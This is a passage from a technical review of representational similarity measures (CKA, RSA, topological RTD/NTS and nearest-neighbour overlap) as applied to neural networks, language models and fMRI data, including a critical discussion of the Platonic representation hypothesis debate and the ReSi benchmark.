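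CKA's failure is less clear than it appears from the table. If the points are assigned to clusters at random, their original positions don't predict which cluster they join. Linear CKA should then be about 0.02 for three or more clusters, and the small changes are mostly sampling noise. A score this low means the arrangements are almost unrelated to the original cloud, which is reasonable for a comparison of shared distances but does not help track the number of clusters.

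Barannikov and colleagues also compared two-dimensional maps of handwritten digits made by UMAP, a method that places similar images close together. The maps differed in the number of neighbours that UMAP considered for each image, from 10 to 200. RTD rose steadily as the difference in this number grew, while CKA varied irregularly. RTD's advantage was less clear in tests on trained networks. It largely agreed with CKA in comparisons of layers, and 1 − CKA mostly tracked error rates more closely than RTD did.

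### Ten small image networks

Wang and Hu trained ten copies of an eight-layer convolutional network from different random starting weights. Each network classified small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection with more than 89% accuracy. Wang and Hu recorded every layer's responses to 5,000 test images and averaged the comparisons between layers over all 45 pairs of networks. They used only 500 images for the full RTD, because even 1,000 would have taken several days.

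With CKA, RSA and NTS, similarity between convolutional layers fell smoothly as the layers got further apart. RTD, RTD-lite and SRTD-lite gave irregular results, in which the first layer was sometimes closer to the eighth than the fourth was. Wang and Hu attribute the irregularity to the lack of normalisation, since dividing by a quantile does not make two layers' distances fully comparable.

After the eighth layer, each network averages each of its 64 channels over all positions in the image, which discards the locations of features. All the topological scores dropped sharply at this final pooling step, but the CKA and RSA scores did not. Wang and Hu interpret the drop as a sign of a change in function that distance-based measures do not detect.

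Pooling changes the information available to the network, but the experiment had no independent measure of how large that change should look. Averaging over positions may preserve the large distances between classes while changing which images within a class are nearest to each other. RSA and CKA mostly reflect the large distances, whereas a spanning tree contains every stimulus's link to its nearest neighbour. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for pairs of vision and language models, about 88% of the links shared by two trees were nearest-neighbour links. Comparing nearest neighbours directly might therefore have revealed the same drop without any trees.

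RTD also does not give irregular results for every network. Tulchinskii and colleagues trained ten convolutional networks of another design on CIFAR-10 and tried to identify each layer by finding the most similar layer in another copy. They identified the correct layer 98% of the time with both RTD and RTD-lite, and 96% of the time with CKA.

Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *ReSi*, tested 24 similarity measures on many kinds of network. In one test, they checked whether dissimilarity increased with the number of layers between two layers of the same network. In another, they compared the last hidden layers of ten networks that differed only in their random training conditions, and checked whether dissimilarity tracked differences in the networks' output probabilities. The table shows the rank correlations for a network that classifies points in a graph (GraphSAGE), a language model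 (BERT) and an image classifier (ResNet18):

| Test | Network | RTD | CKA | RSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of layers apart | GraphSAGE | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| | BERT | 0.39 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| | ResNet18 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Difference in outputs | GraphSAGE | −0.14 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| | BERT | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| | ResNet18 | −0.18 | 0.30 | 0.12 |

RTD ordered the layers of ResNet18 better than CKA did, but ordered those of BERT poorly. For every network, it was the weakest of the three measures at tracking differences in outputs, although Barannikov and colleagues had presented it partly as a guide to disagreement between networks' predictions. Across all its tests, *ReSi* rates topological measures below those based on alignment, distance matrices or neighbours, but its topological group contains only RTD and IMD.

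### Scores that grow with the number of points

RTD and its relatives add up interval lengths, so their totals tend to grow with the number of stimuli. Adding a distant second copy of the four stimuli to the earlier example, with the same distance between the copies in both layers, would raise RTD-lite(A, B) from 2 to 4 but leave both versions of NTS at 1. Using the same number of stimuli in every comparison removes most of this problem, which is one advantage of the original RTD's fixed subsets of 500.

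The problem is harder to avoid when the points are the words of a text. Tulchinskii and colleagues compared the language model LLaMA2-7B with a version its developers had trained further for conversation. They treated each token as a point and used RTD-lite to compare the two models' internal patterns for the same text, layer by layer. They used 1,000 ordinary texts and 1,000 dialogues. The average score was similar for the two kinds of text up to layer 15. The difference then grew and exceeded two standard deviations from layer 24 onwards.

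They conclude that conversational training significantly changes only the weights of the later layers. But the ordinary texts averaged 320 tokens and the dialogues 181. If the two models differ more per token in the later layers, the totals will grow faster from layer to layer for the longer texts, even if the kind of text makes no difference. A later layer's responses also depend on all the layers before it, so small changes in early weights could accumulate, and the layers where the responses differ may not be the ones whose weights changed.

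### Seventeen language models

Wang and Hu used NTS to look for family relationships among 17 language models, including some from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral, InternLM and Baichuan families. They gave each model the same 1,000 questions with answers from TruthfulQA, a collection designed to elicit common falsehoods, and recorded the response pattern at the last token. They compared the models at the sixth layer.

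CKA was above 0.8 for most pairs of models outside the Llama family, which made it hard to tell families apart. NTS scores were more spread out. The two measures differed most clearly on a model that DeepSeek made by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on another model's outputs, a process called distillation. CKA between this model and the original Qwen model was surprisingly low, while NTS-E was high.

Wang and Hu compared layers within each model, using TruthfulQA and a second collection about toxic language. On both, NTS produced similar patterns for models from the same family, while CKA did so consistently only for InternLM. Wang and Hu conclude that further training can change the distances in a representation while preserving the order in which its clusters merge.

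The evidence for this is limited. Wang and Hu tested only one distilled model, and they chose the sixth layer because it distinguished the models best. They also standardised the activations before computing NTS, which prevents a few units with very large values from dominating the distances. Without this step, NTS scores were surprisingly low, especially for the Llama models. Wang and Hu describe the step only for NTS, and if they computed CKA from the raw activations, the same large values may explain some of its saturation and therefore part of the contrast between NTS and CKA.

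SRTD-lite gave the opposite result for the distilled model. The divergence between that model and its parent was 80, compared with 47 between InternLM2.5 and Mistral, which come from different companies. So not every topological score detects the preserved relationship.

Wang and Hu attribute such results to a few very long intervals. A single interval did dominate the total on another set of sentences, but for the distilled model and its parent, the three longest intervals add up to less than 1.8 of the total of 80, so most of the divergence came from many smaller differences.

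The intervals are more useful for finding what differs, because each one identifies a pair of stimuli. The longest interval for these two models, at 0.60, involved a question about which relatives it is illegal to marry in Canada and a similar one about the United Kingdom, both with the answer "Parents or grandparents". The second longest joined questions about the bell-ringer of Notre Dame and Leonardo DiCaprio's love life, both with the answer "I have no comment". One possible reason is that one model's response at the last token depends mainly on the wording of the answer, while the other's retains more of the question.

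## Shared nearest neighbours across models

Counting the nearest neighbours that two models share is a simpler comparison than matching spanning trees. This count is central to a dispute about whether large neural networks, even those trained on different kinds of data, are converging on one representation of the world.

### Counting the neighbours two models share

For stimulus i, let A(i) and B(i) be the sets of its k nearest neighbours in two models. With n stimuli, the mutual nearest-neighbour overlap is

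overlap = (1/n) Σᵢ |A(i) ∩ B(i)| / k

Suppose layer A places a cat, a dog, a car and a bus at 0, 1, 5 and 6, as before, while layer B places the cat at 0, the car at 1, the dog at 3 and the bus at 4. These are the neighbours for k = 2:

| Stimulus | Two nearest in A | Two nearest in B | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | dog, car | car, dog | 2 of 2 |
| Dog | cat, car | bus, car | 1 of 2 |
| Car | bus, dog | cat, dog | 1 of 2 |
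| Bus | car, dog | dog, car | 2 of 2 |

The overlap is 0.75. At k = 1 it is 0, because every stimulus has a different nearest neighbour in the two layers. At k = 3 it is 1 for any two layers, because all the other stimuli count as neighbours.

The chance level explains much of this variation. If the two models are unrelated, a stimulus's neighbour in A is equally likely to hold any of the n − 1 places in B's ranking, and the stimuli in the first k places are its neighbours in B. The probability that a neighbour in A is also a neighbour in B, and therefore the expected overlap, is k/(n − 1). For the four stimuli at k = 2 this is 0.67, so a score of 0.75 is weak evidence that the models are similar. For k = 10 and n = 1,000 it is 0.01.

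Unlike a graph with a distance threshold, this measure gives every stimulus exactly k neighbours, however isolated the stimulus is. It doesn't account for how far away those neighbours are.

### The Platonic hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that deep networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which they likened to Plato's ideal reality. They gave a vision model an image and a language model its caption, and treated the two as one stimulus. Their main evidence was that the overlap between the models' nearest-neighbour sets (k = 10), measured on 1,024 image–caption pairs from Wikipedia, rose with the language model's performance.

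The overlap rose from a low level. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, measured an overlap of 0.135 on these pairs between the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA 3B. This is about 14 times the chance level, but the models shared, on average, only 1.35 of every ten neighbours.

### Why larger networks score higher

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two ways a larger network can get a higher similarity score without being more similar.

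A layer's width, or number of units, affects CKA, which compares tables of inner products between patterns. The diagonal of each table holds every pattern's product with itself, and these entries are large however the analyst pairs the stimuli. When a layer has many units and there are few stimuli, the patterns are nearly at right angles to each other, so the other entries are small and any two tables look alike.

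Shi and colleagues give the exact average of linear CKA over random pairings as √(P_A P_B)/(n − 1), where n is the number of stimuli and P is a layer's effective dimension. The effective dimension is the square of the layer's total variance divided by the sum of the squared variances along its principal components. With 1,024 stimuli, two layers with an effective dimension of 50 have a chance CKA of 0.05, and two with 400 have 0.39. CKA also overstates real similarity. In one model that Gröger and colleagues analyse, the true CKA is 0.25, but with a fixed number of stimuli the measured value approaches 1 as the number of units grows. The chance level of neighbour overlap does not depend on the number of units.

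The other is depth, because researchers seldom know in advance which layers correspond, so they often compare all of them and report the highest score. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers, and two 48-layer networks have 2,304. If the scores of unrelated layers were independent and normally distributed, the highest would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average for the shallower networks and 3.5 for the deeper ones. The real effect is smaller because nearby layers resemble each other.

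### Calibration by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects with a permutation test. Like the earlier test that searches over thresholds, it repeats the whole search on shuffled data:

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest, s.
2. Shuffle the order of the stimuli in one model, using the same shuffle for all its layers. Each image now has a random caption.
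3. Compute all the scores again and keep the highest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, for example 500 times.
5. Sort the 501 highest scores, including the real one, and take the 476th from the bottom as the threshold c. Unrelated models exceed it at most 5% of the time.
6. Report (s − c)/(1 − c), or 0 if s is below c.

Suppose two small models have a raw score of 0.30 and a threshold of 0.10, while two large models have a raw score of 0.45 and a threshold of 0.35. The calibrated scores are 0.22 and 0.15, so the large pair now looks less similar than the small pair. Shuffling breaks only the correspondence between models and leaves the geometry within each model intact. It assumes that the stimuli are interchangeable, but some are not, such as successive moments of a film.

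Gröger and colleagues applied this to 12 language models from three families and 17 vision models from five, which make 204 pairs, using the same 1,024 image–caption pairs as Huh and colleagues. The table shows how strongly each score correlated with the language models' capability:

| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA, which a formula corrects for chance | 0.65 | −0.01 |
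| Procrustes (48 pairs only) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Calibration removed most of the trend in the global measures, but all 204 pairs were still significantly more similar than chance on both kinds of measure. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a narrower claim, the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, that networks are converging on which stimuli are near each other. They found the same pattern with videos and text.

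They also conclude that the models do not agree on the distances to those neighbours. Their evidence comes from Gaussian-weighted CKA, which weights a pair of stimuli at distance d by exp(−d²/(2σ²)). At σ = 0.1, the raw scores were near 1, but the calibrated scores were near 0.

This test is weaker than it seems because, at σ = 0.1, hardly any pairs except near-duplicates affect the score. Koepke and colleagues report that the cosine similarity between an item and its nearest neighbour in this dataset averages 0.80 in DINOv2 and 0.50 in OpenLLaMA. For patterns scaled to length 1, as in Huh and colleagues' procedure, these similarities correspond to distances of 0.63 and 1.00, which receive weights of about e⁻²⁰ and e⁻⁵⁰. At σ = 0.5, where ordinary neighbours do affect the score, Gröger and colleagues found significant agreement, which rose with model size at first and then levelled off.

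### Separating scale from kind

You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, object that a comparison of neighbour overlap with CKA changes two things at once. Neighbour overlap is local and considers only which stimuli are related, while CKA is global and depends on numerical values. They therefore used four measures:

| Scale | Relations only | Relations and distances |
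|---|---|---|
| Local | Shared nearest neighbours | Shared neighbours, weighted by how well their distances agree |
| Global | Shared spanning-tree links | Shared tree links, weighted by how well their lengths agree |

The global score is the fraction of a spanning tree's n − 1 links that the two trees share. In the four-stimulus example, each tree follows the order of the stimuli along the line: cat, dog, car, bus in layer A and cat, car, dog, bus in layer B. The trees share only the link between dog and car, so the score is 1/3. The chance level is 2/n, because each tree uses n − 1 of the n(n − 1)/2 possible links. For 1,024 stimuli this is 0.2%.

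To include distances, You and colleagues divide each model's distances by their 0.9 quantile and give every shared link the weight

(shorter length / longer length)^(1/t)

where a smaller t demands closer agreement. If a link is 0.5 long in one model and 0.6 in the other, its weight is 0.83 at t = 1, 0.16 at t = 0.1 and practically 0 at t = 0.01.

They used the same set of 204 model pairs and 1,024 stimuli, with k = 10 and 500 shuffles. Both relational measures were above chance for every pair of models and generally rose with model size. Across the 204 pairs, the local and global scores had a rank correlation of 0.968. The next table shows how much of each calibrated score remained as the distance requirement tightened, and the average rank correlation between score and model size within families. Each cell gives the local value first and the global value second:

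| Distance requirement | Score remaining | Trend with language-model size | Trend with vision-model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% / 100% | 0.91 / 0.77 | 0.76 / 0.89 |
| t = 1 | 86% / 83% | 0.74 / 0.65 | 0.78 / 0.85 |
| t = 0.1 | 39% / 35% | 0.38 / 0.39 | 0.71 / 0.72 |
| t = 0.01 | 5.8% / 5.5% | 0.27 / 0.35 | 0.62 / 0.59 |
| t = 0.0001 | 0.08% / 0.23% | 0.29 / 0.13 | 0.36 / −0.17 |

You and colleagues conclude that relations converge at both scales and that distances converge much less. They obtained similar results with 143 pairs of video and language models on 1,024 videos, where 29% of both scores remained at t = 0.1.

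The falling scores are weak evidence for this, because a stricter requirement lowers any score unless the distances match exactly. At t = 1, the weight is the ratio of the two lengths, so the 86% suggests that shared neighbours typically differ in distance by about 15 to 20%. If the logarithms of the length ratios followed an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.17, the local scores would fall to 86%, 37% and 6%, which is very close to what You and colleagues found. The whole column may therefore reflect one moderate mismatch, scored under increasingly strict requirements.

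The trends with model size are better evidence, as You et al. recognise. For language models, the local trend falls from 0.91 to 0.38 at t = 0.1, when many shared neighbours still contribute. For vision models it hardly falls, from 0.76 to 0.71. At stricter settings, noise alone could weaken the trends. For example, if two trees share 75 links, 5.5% of that overlap is about four links. The contrast between relations and distances is therefore clear for language-model size, but much less clear for vision-model size.

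### How much the trees add

The local and global scores match closely partly by construction, because a spanning tree always links each stimulus to its nearest neighbour. In Shi and colleagues' data, these links made up about 85% of each tree and a slightly larger share of the links that two trees had in common. Tree overlap is therefore mostly nearest-neighbour overlap at k = 1.

The other links, which Shi and colleagues call bridges, join groups of nearest neighbours. If convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods, it should appear in the bridges. In at least 93% of the 136 model pairs they tested, the trees shared more bridges than expected by chance. But the number of shared bridges had no clear trend with model size. In the BLOOMZ family of language models, the correlation between the two was 0.57, with a corrected p-value of 0.23.

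### What the calibration assumes

Shi and colleagues also question whether Gröger and colleagues' calibration shows that global convergence is absent. The highest real score and the highest shuffled score can come from different layers. Suppose one pair of layers scores 0.40 on the real data and 0.05 when shuffled, while another scores 0.30 and 0.28. The threshold for the highest score will be near 0.28, so the calibrated score is about 0.17. Had the analyst chosen the first pair in advance, the calibrated score would be about 0.37. A larger model can therefore get a lower calibrated score because of a high-dimensional layer that has nothing to do with the match.

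They tested this on four families of language models, using the correlation between model size and the highest CKA score:

| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend remained only in Pythia, where the raw score grew faster than the threshold. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of each model, calibration did not reverse the trend in any family. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA results come from only three model sizes each, so they are weak evidence about the effect of size, but they show how much the result depends on the procedure.

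The two groups also report different results for unbiased CKA, whose chance level is already zero. Shi and colleagues found that its trend changed by at most 0.06 in their tests, while Gröger and colleagues found that the trend vanished. This may be because Shi and colleagues measured trends within model families, while Gröger and colleagues pooled all the models.

Neighbour overlap can also depend on such choices. Huh and colleagues' procedure clips extreme activations before scaling each pattern to length 1. Shi and colleagues found that, in the BLOOMZ family, the correlation between model size and overlap at the middle layer was 0.84 with clipping and −0.92 without it. A few very large activations can thus determine whether the same models appear to converge or diverge.

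### Ten neighbours among a thousand or a million

The meaning of k depends on the number of stimuli. Suppose two models sort 1,100 images into the same 100 categories of 11, but order the images within each category at random. Every image has ten others in its category, so the overlap at k = 10 is 100%. If the experimenter adds images until each category has 1,100, each model's ten nearest neighbours become a random draw from 1,099 images, and the overlap falls to about 0.9% even though the models have not changed. With k = 1,100, or 1% of the images, the overlap would still be almost 100%.

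Koepke and colleagues found much the same in real models. They kept the original 1,024 items as queries but searched for their neighbours in larger collections. For DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA, the overlap at k = 10 fell from 0.135 to 0.008 with 15 million items, but it was stable when k was 1% of the collection. With a million items, stronger language models no longer matched vision models better at k = 10, but they did at 1%. Koepke and colleagues therefore argue that the "local" agreement in the earlier studies was agreement about broad categories, since ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1%.

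Some scores fall less with larger collections. Pairs of models trained on the same kind of data kept overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 at the larger scales. Shi and colleagues, using up to 16,384 images, found that overlap at k = 10 hardly changed for copies of one language model trained from different random starts. So the sharp drop in overlap between image and text models reflects a real difference in how the models arrange similar items, which 1,024 stimuli were too few to reveal.

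The overlap fell when Koepke and colleagues added several captions for each image, or several images for each caption. With several captions per image, a caption's nearest neighbours may be other descriptions of the same picture, while the image model has only one picture for all of them. In separate tests with RSA and CKA, longer captions increased the agreement between vision and language models, but only up to about 100 to 250 words.

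The trend with capability may not continue indefinitely. Koepke and colleagues compared 55 language models with DINOv2. When they measured capability by tests of reasoning and knowledge, the newer models did not follow the line fitted to the older ones. The line still had some predictive value on two measures closer to predicting text.

### Are neighbours the part that models share?

The case for neighbour relations is strongest when k is about 1% of the stimuli. At that value, the measure has a low, known chance level, and its trend with model size remains after calibration for both images and videos. This supports one motivation for topological RSA, that neighbours may stay the same when exact distances vary between systems.

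But distances between remote stimuli are also partly shared. Koepke and colleagues averaged the responses to each category of photographs in ImageNet and compared the order of the distances between these averages across models. The correlation between vision and language models was 0.79, compared with 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models. This counts against the idea that the placement of remote clusters varies freely between trained networks, which Lin and Kriegeskorte used to justify compressing large distances.

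The models also differ in which pairs of points are closer, not just in how they stretch the same arrangement. Gröger and colleagues suggest that different training methods change the scale of distances but preserve the order of neighbours. Shi and colleagues tested a related idea by predicting one model's squared distances from another's. Allowing any increasing curve, rather than only a straight line, explained at most about another 0.1% of the mismatch. Topological methods therefore cannot remove most of the remaining disagreement by ignoring monotone distortions.

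Summaries that ignore which stimulus is which can hide this disagreement. In *On the Spectral Geometry of Cross-Modal Representations*, Sarkar (2026) built neighbour graphs with k = 15 for 1,000 captioned photographs in a vision model and a language model. The two graphs had similar eigenvalues, which summarise how well connected each graph is at different scales, but their eigenvectors, which show where the stimuli lie in that structure, did not match. Some of the mismatch may be noise, because individual eigenvectors are unstable when their eigenvalues are close together.

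None of these experiments included a brain. Two models might share five of every ten neighbours while a brain area shared none of the ten with either. Models can also agree for reasons that don't apply to brains, such as training on overlapping internet data. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) notes that Huh and colleagues mention brains only briefly, and treats the link to brains as a separate prediction. If scale and training move models towards a representation that brains share, both should also improve the match with brain recordings.

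Testing that prediction with neighbour overlap is difficult because brain experiments use few stimuli. Lin and Kriegeskorte's fMRI test used 62 images, so ten neighbours are about a sixth of the set and the chance level at k = 10 is 16%. Using k = 1 lowers the chance level to 1.6%, but the score then depends on the smallest distances, whose order measurement noise changes most easily.

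## Tests in which the right answer is known

The true similarity between a network layer and a brain area is unknown, so researchers cannot check a measure's rating of it, but they can test the measure on cases where they know the correct match. For example, one person's primary visual cortex (V1) should match another person's V1 better than it matches a face-selective area. If topological summaries identified such matches more often than distances did, this would suggest that the summaries discard more noise than useful information.

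### Identifying a brain region in another person

Lin and Kriegeskorte ran this test on existing fMRI recordings from 24 people who had viewed 62 colour images of faces, objects and places. They used eight visual regions: V1, V2, V3, the object-selective lateral occipital complex, two face areas, a place area and the anterior temporal lobe. For each choice of the thresholds l and u, the procedure was:

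1. Set one person aside and average the RGTMs of the other 23 people, separately for each region.
2. Take the RGTM of one of the held-out person's regions and find the average with the smallest Euclidean distance to it.
3. Count the identification as correct if that average comes from the same region.
4. Repeat for every region and every person.

Suppose a held-out matrix has the entries 0, 0.4 and 1 for three pairs of images. One region's average is (0.1, 0.8, 0.9) and another's is (0.7, 0.2, 0.9). The squared distances are 0.18 and 0.54, so the procedure chooses the first region. The real test consists of 192 such choices, each among eight regions, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

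Lin and Kriegeskorte drew ten random pairs of thresholds from each of five zones: geometry-sensitive, topology-sensitive, local extractors, global extractors and an intermediate zone. They resampled both people and images 1,000 times to estimate how much the accuracy would vary in a new experiment.

The best single setting was l = 0.40 and u = 0.65, but others came close. Topology-sensitive and geometry-sensitive settings did not differ significantly (p = 0.434). Local extractors did worse than both (p = 0.005 each) and worse than intermediate settings (p = 0.045). No other difference between zones was significant. Five zones allow ten comparisons, so a Bonferroni correction would require p-values of 0.005 or less. The two results at p = 0.005 would just meet that threshold, but the one at p = 0.045 would not.

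The lack of a significant difference between topology and geometry does not show that they work equally well. With 24 people, a p-value of 0.434 corresponds to a difference of about 0.8 standard errors, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1.3 to 2.9 standard errors. The experiment did detect a difference between topology-sensitive settings and local extractors, of about 3.1 standard errors. If the standard errors were similar, it could have missed a difference between topology and geometry that was almost as large.

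It is also unclear how much fine structure the test requires. With the best thresholds, the matrix mostly divides pairs of images into similar and dissimilar. The images came from a few broad categories, and a face area may be easy to recognise because it separates faces from everything else. Repeating the test with images from one category would show whether the matrices also capture finer distinctions that are consistent across people.

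### Identifying a layer in another copy of a network

Lin and Kriegeskorte then replaced people with ten copies of All-CNN-C, a nine-layer convolutional network. They trained the copies from different random starting weights to classify small photographs, then showed them the same 62 images. The task was to identify each layer of a held-out copy from the average matrices of the other nine copies. This time they could control the noise by adding normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ to the distances.

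When the noise level σ was below 0.2, topology-sensitive and geometry-sensitive settings again did not differ significantly. At 0.2 and above, the geometry-sensitive settings were better, and the best thresholds moved closer to those that give the ordinary RDM as the noise increased. Local extractors were sometimes significantly worse here too. Shortest-path matrices (RGDMs) became less accurate as l increased.

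The result at high noise is partly due to the type of noise. If every distance has an independent, normally distributed error of the same size, the most likely source is the candidate whose untransformed matrix is closest to the data. Thresholding discards information that this rule uses. When the errors are large compared with the differences between layers, recording only whether a distance exceeds a threshold preserves at most 64% of the information about its true value. This falls to 44% if the true value is one standard deviation of the error away from the threshold.

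Real measurement noise has a different structure from the simulated noise. An error in the response to one image affects all 61 of that image's distances, and the size of each distance's error depends on how large the distance is. The simulation is therefore weak evidence that compression would hurt in a noisy fMRI experiment. But it is the only part of the study that varied the noise directly, and it provides no evidence that compression helps.

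Lin and Kriegeskorte also argue for compression on the grounds that large distances vary from one brain or trained network to another without affecting function. The low-noise results bear on this argument because, with little added noise, most of the variation between copies comes from their random starting weights. If this variation were concentrated in the large distances, compressing them should have improved identification, but it made no significant difference.

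The topological matrices separate the layers more clearly than the RDMs do in multidimensional scaling plots with one dot for each layer of each copy. The RDMs put several layers in one cluster, while the RGTMs and RGDMs spread them out in a smoother progression from early to late. However, Lin and Kriegeskorte drew the topological plots using the thresholds that had identified layers most accurately, and the RDM has no thresholds to tune. Despite the clearer separation in two dimensions, layers were not significantly easier to identify from the full topological matrices than from the full RDMs.

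### What equal accuracy means

The best setting in the brain test preserves the order of only about a quarter of the distances and reduces each of the rest to 0 or 1, without making identification worse. Lin and Kriegeskorte conclude that topological descriptors capture most of the information that distinguishes regions and layers.

The results support a weaker conclusion, that the discarded details are unnecessary for this task. Those details could still be informative if other parts of the matrix contain the same information. Global extractors, which keep only differences among the largest distances, were not significantly worse than the topology-sensitive settings either, although accuracy seemed to decline when both thresholds were high. The eight regions may be different enough that many partial descriptions are enough to distinguish them. A test with more similar candidates, such as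 neighbouring layers of a deeper network, would make it easier to see what is lost in compression.

Lin and Kriegeskorte state in their discussion that topological RSA "did not outperform conventional RSA" at either task. They recommend that researchers whose models predict full geometries continue to use distances, and say that topology may not be needed to suppress unwanted variation. They see testing theories that predict only how responses connect as the main reason to use topological RSA.

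They are less cautious when they summarize their results. In the abstract, they describe topology-sensitive summaries as robust to noise and differences between individuals, which is fair if it means that these summaries still work despite such variation. But in a short statement of the paper's significance, they call topology "a more robust signature" of a region's function, and Lin claims greater robustness in a section heading of the thesis. The experiments do not show that topology is more robust than geometry, and geometry did better at high noise in the network test.

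### Separating regions and model families

Similar tests without topological measures show how strong a competitor RSA is. In *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025) used fMRI responses in ten visual regions from four people who viewed the same 1,000 photographs. They tested whether a region resembled the same region in another person more than it resembled that person's other regions. Their score, d′, is the average similarity of matching pairs minus that of non-matching pairs, divided by the typical spread within each group.

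They also tested 35 vision models, where matching pairs were models with the same type of architecture and training:

| Measure | d′ for model families |
|---|---|
| RSA | 3.95 |
| Linear CKA | 3.91 |
| Soft matching, which pairs up individual units | 3.59 |
| Procrustes alignment | 2.96 |
| Linear prediction of one model from another | 2.09 |
| SVCCA | 1.02 |

Similarly, in the brain recordings, measures that preserve distances or the roles of individual units separated regions better than more flexible mappings did. This fits Lin and Kriegeskorte's finding that the RDM is hard to outperform.

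Wu and colleagues then combined all the measures and obtained a much higher d′ of 12.42 for the models and 21.45 for the brain regions. For each measure, they built a graph linking every model or region to the five most similar to it, then repeatedly blended the graphs so that links supported by several measures became stronger. These graphs link whole models or regions rather than stimuli, so the improvement is not evidence for topological RSA.

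Some of the improvement may also come from sharpening the contrast between groups. Suppose matching pairs have similarities of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and non-matching pairs have 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. The groups do not overlap, so every pair can already be classified correctly, and d′ is 4.9. Moving every value halfway towards its group's average doubles d′ to 9.8 without making classification more accurate.

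A second score, the probability that a random matching pair is more similar than a random non-matching pair, does not have this problem. It is 0.5 by chance and 1 at best. In *Measuring the Measures*, Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025) reported 0.93 for RSA, 0.90 for both soft matching and Procrustes alignment, and 0.81 for linear prediction. RSA's advantage over Procrustes alignment is therefore smaller than d′ suggests. They caution that the "right answer" in this test is an assumption, because models from different families can converge on similar representations.

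### How ReSi constructs its answers

The broadest comparison that includes topological measures is the ReSi benchmark by Klabunde and colleagues, which covers 14 network architectures and seven datasets. Three of its six tests compare groups of networks that differ in one aspect of their training:

- **Random labels.** Some networks learn from correct labels, and others from data in which a share of the labels is random, so that they have to memorise them.
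- **Shortcuts.** A clue in the training data reveals the right answer with varying reliability. In the image version, the clue is a small dot whose colour can indicate the class.
- **Augmentation.** The groups train on data with different amounts of alteration, such as noise added to images.

Each group usually has five networks with different random seeds, and a good measure should rate networks in the same group as more similar than networks in different groups. Klabunde and colleagues checked that the groups behaved differently and dropped training conditions that overlapped. The score is the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 if every within-group pair is rated more similar than every between-group pair. Three groups of five contain 105 pairs, of which 30 are within a group, so random ratings would score about 0.29.

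Two of the other tests, on the order of layers and on differences in outputs, were described earlier. The sixth uses the same ten networks as the output test to check whether dissimilarity rises with the difference in their accuracy.

The topological measures are RTD and IMD. IMD compares neighbour graphs without matching the stimuli. Three other measures compare each stimulus's ten nearest neighbours. The simplest, Jaccard similarity, divides the number of shared neighbours by the number that appear in either set. If two networks share five of a stimulus's ten neighbours, the Jaccard similarity is 5/15, or 0.33, while the overlap score is 0.5.

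### How the measures rank

No measure did best for every type of network. CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for vision models and eleventh for graph networks, which classify items such as scientific papers linked by citations. Jaccard similarity was the best overall choice for vision models, and all three neighbour-based measures did well on graph networks. Procrustes alignment consistently ranked in the top half, while RSA did not stand out.

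The full results for graph networks are more favourable to topology than the benchmark's low overall rating of topological measures. Averaging the scores over all combinations of network and dataset gives:

| Test | RTD | IMD | Jaccard | CKA | RSA | Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Shortcuts | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
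| Augmentation | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Order of layers | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| Difference in outputs | 0.15 | −0.01 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Difference in accuracy | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.04 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The last three rows are rank correlations. RTD did better than both CKA and RSA on the first four tests but worse on the last two. None of these measures predicted differences in accuracy well, perhaps because networks that differ only in their seeds are almost equally accurate.

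RTD's success on the augmentation test may be specific to graph networks. Such a network typically computes its response to a paper partly from the papers linked to it, and the augmentation removes a random 20% or 80% of those links at each pass through the training data. The test therefore changes connections between the stimuli, which may directly affect which response patterns are neighbours. Recordings of visual cortex have no obvious equivalent to these connections.

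The random-label test has a different weakness, which is that networks in the same group may not represent the stimuli in similar ways. In the graph version, each network in a group receives its own set of random labels, so there is little reason for two of them to place the same stimuli close together. A measure that ignores the pairing of stimuli can still identify the group if the responses have a similar overall shape. IMD is such a measure, and it scored 0.97 on this test for one graph network on a set of 2,708 linked papers. CKA, RSA, Procrustes alignment and Jaccard similarity scored between 0.42 and 0.44, but those low scores may reflect real differences between the representations.

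For language models, the topological measures, RTD and IMD, did worse than measures such as CKA. Averaged over three models and two datasets, the scores on the shortcut test were 0.71 for Jaccard similarity, 0.67 for CKA and RSA, 0.54 for RTD and 0.36 for IMD. CKA's average correlation with differences in outputs was 0.34, compared with 0.09 for RTD and about zero for IMD.

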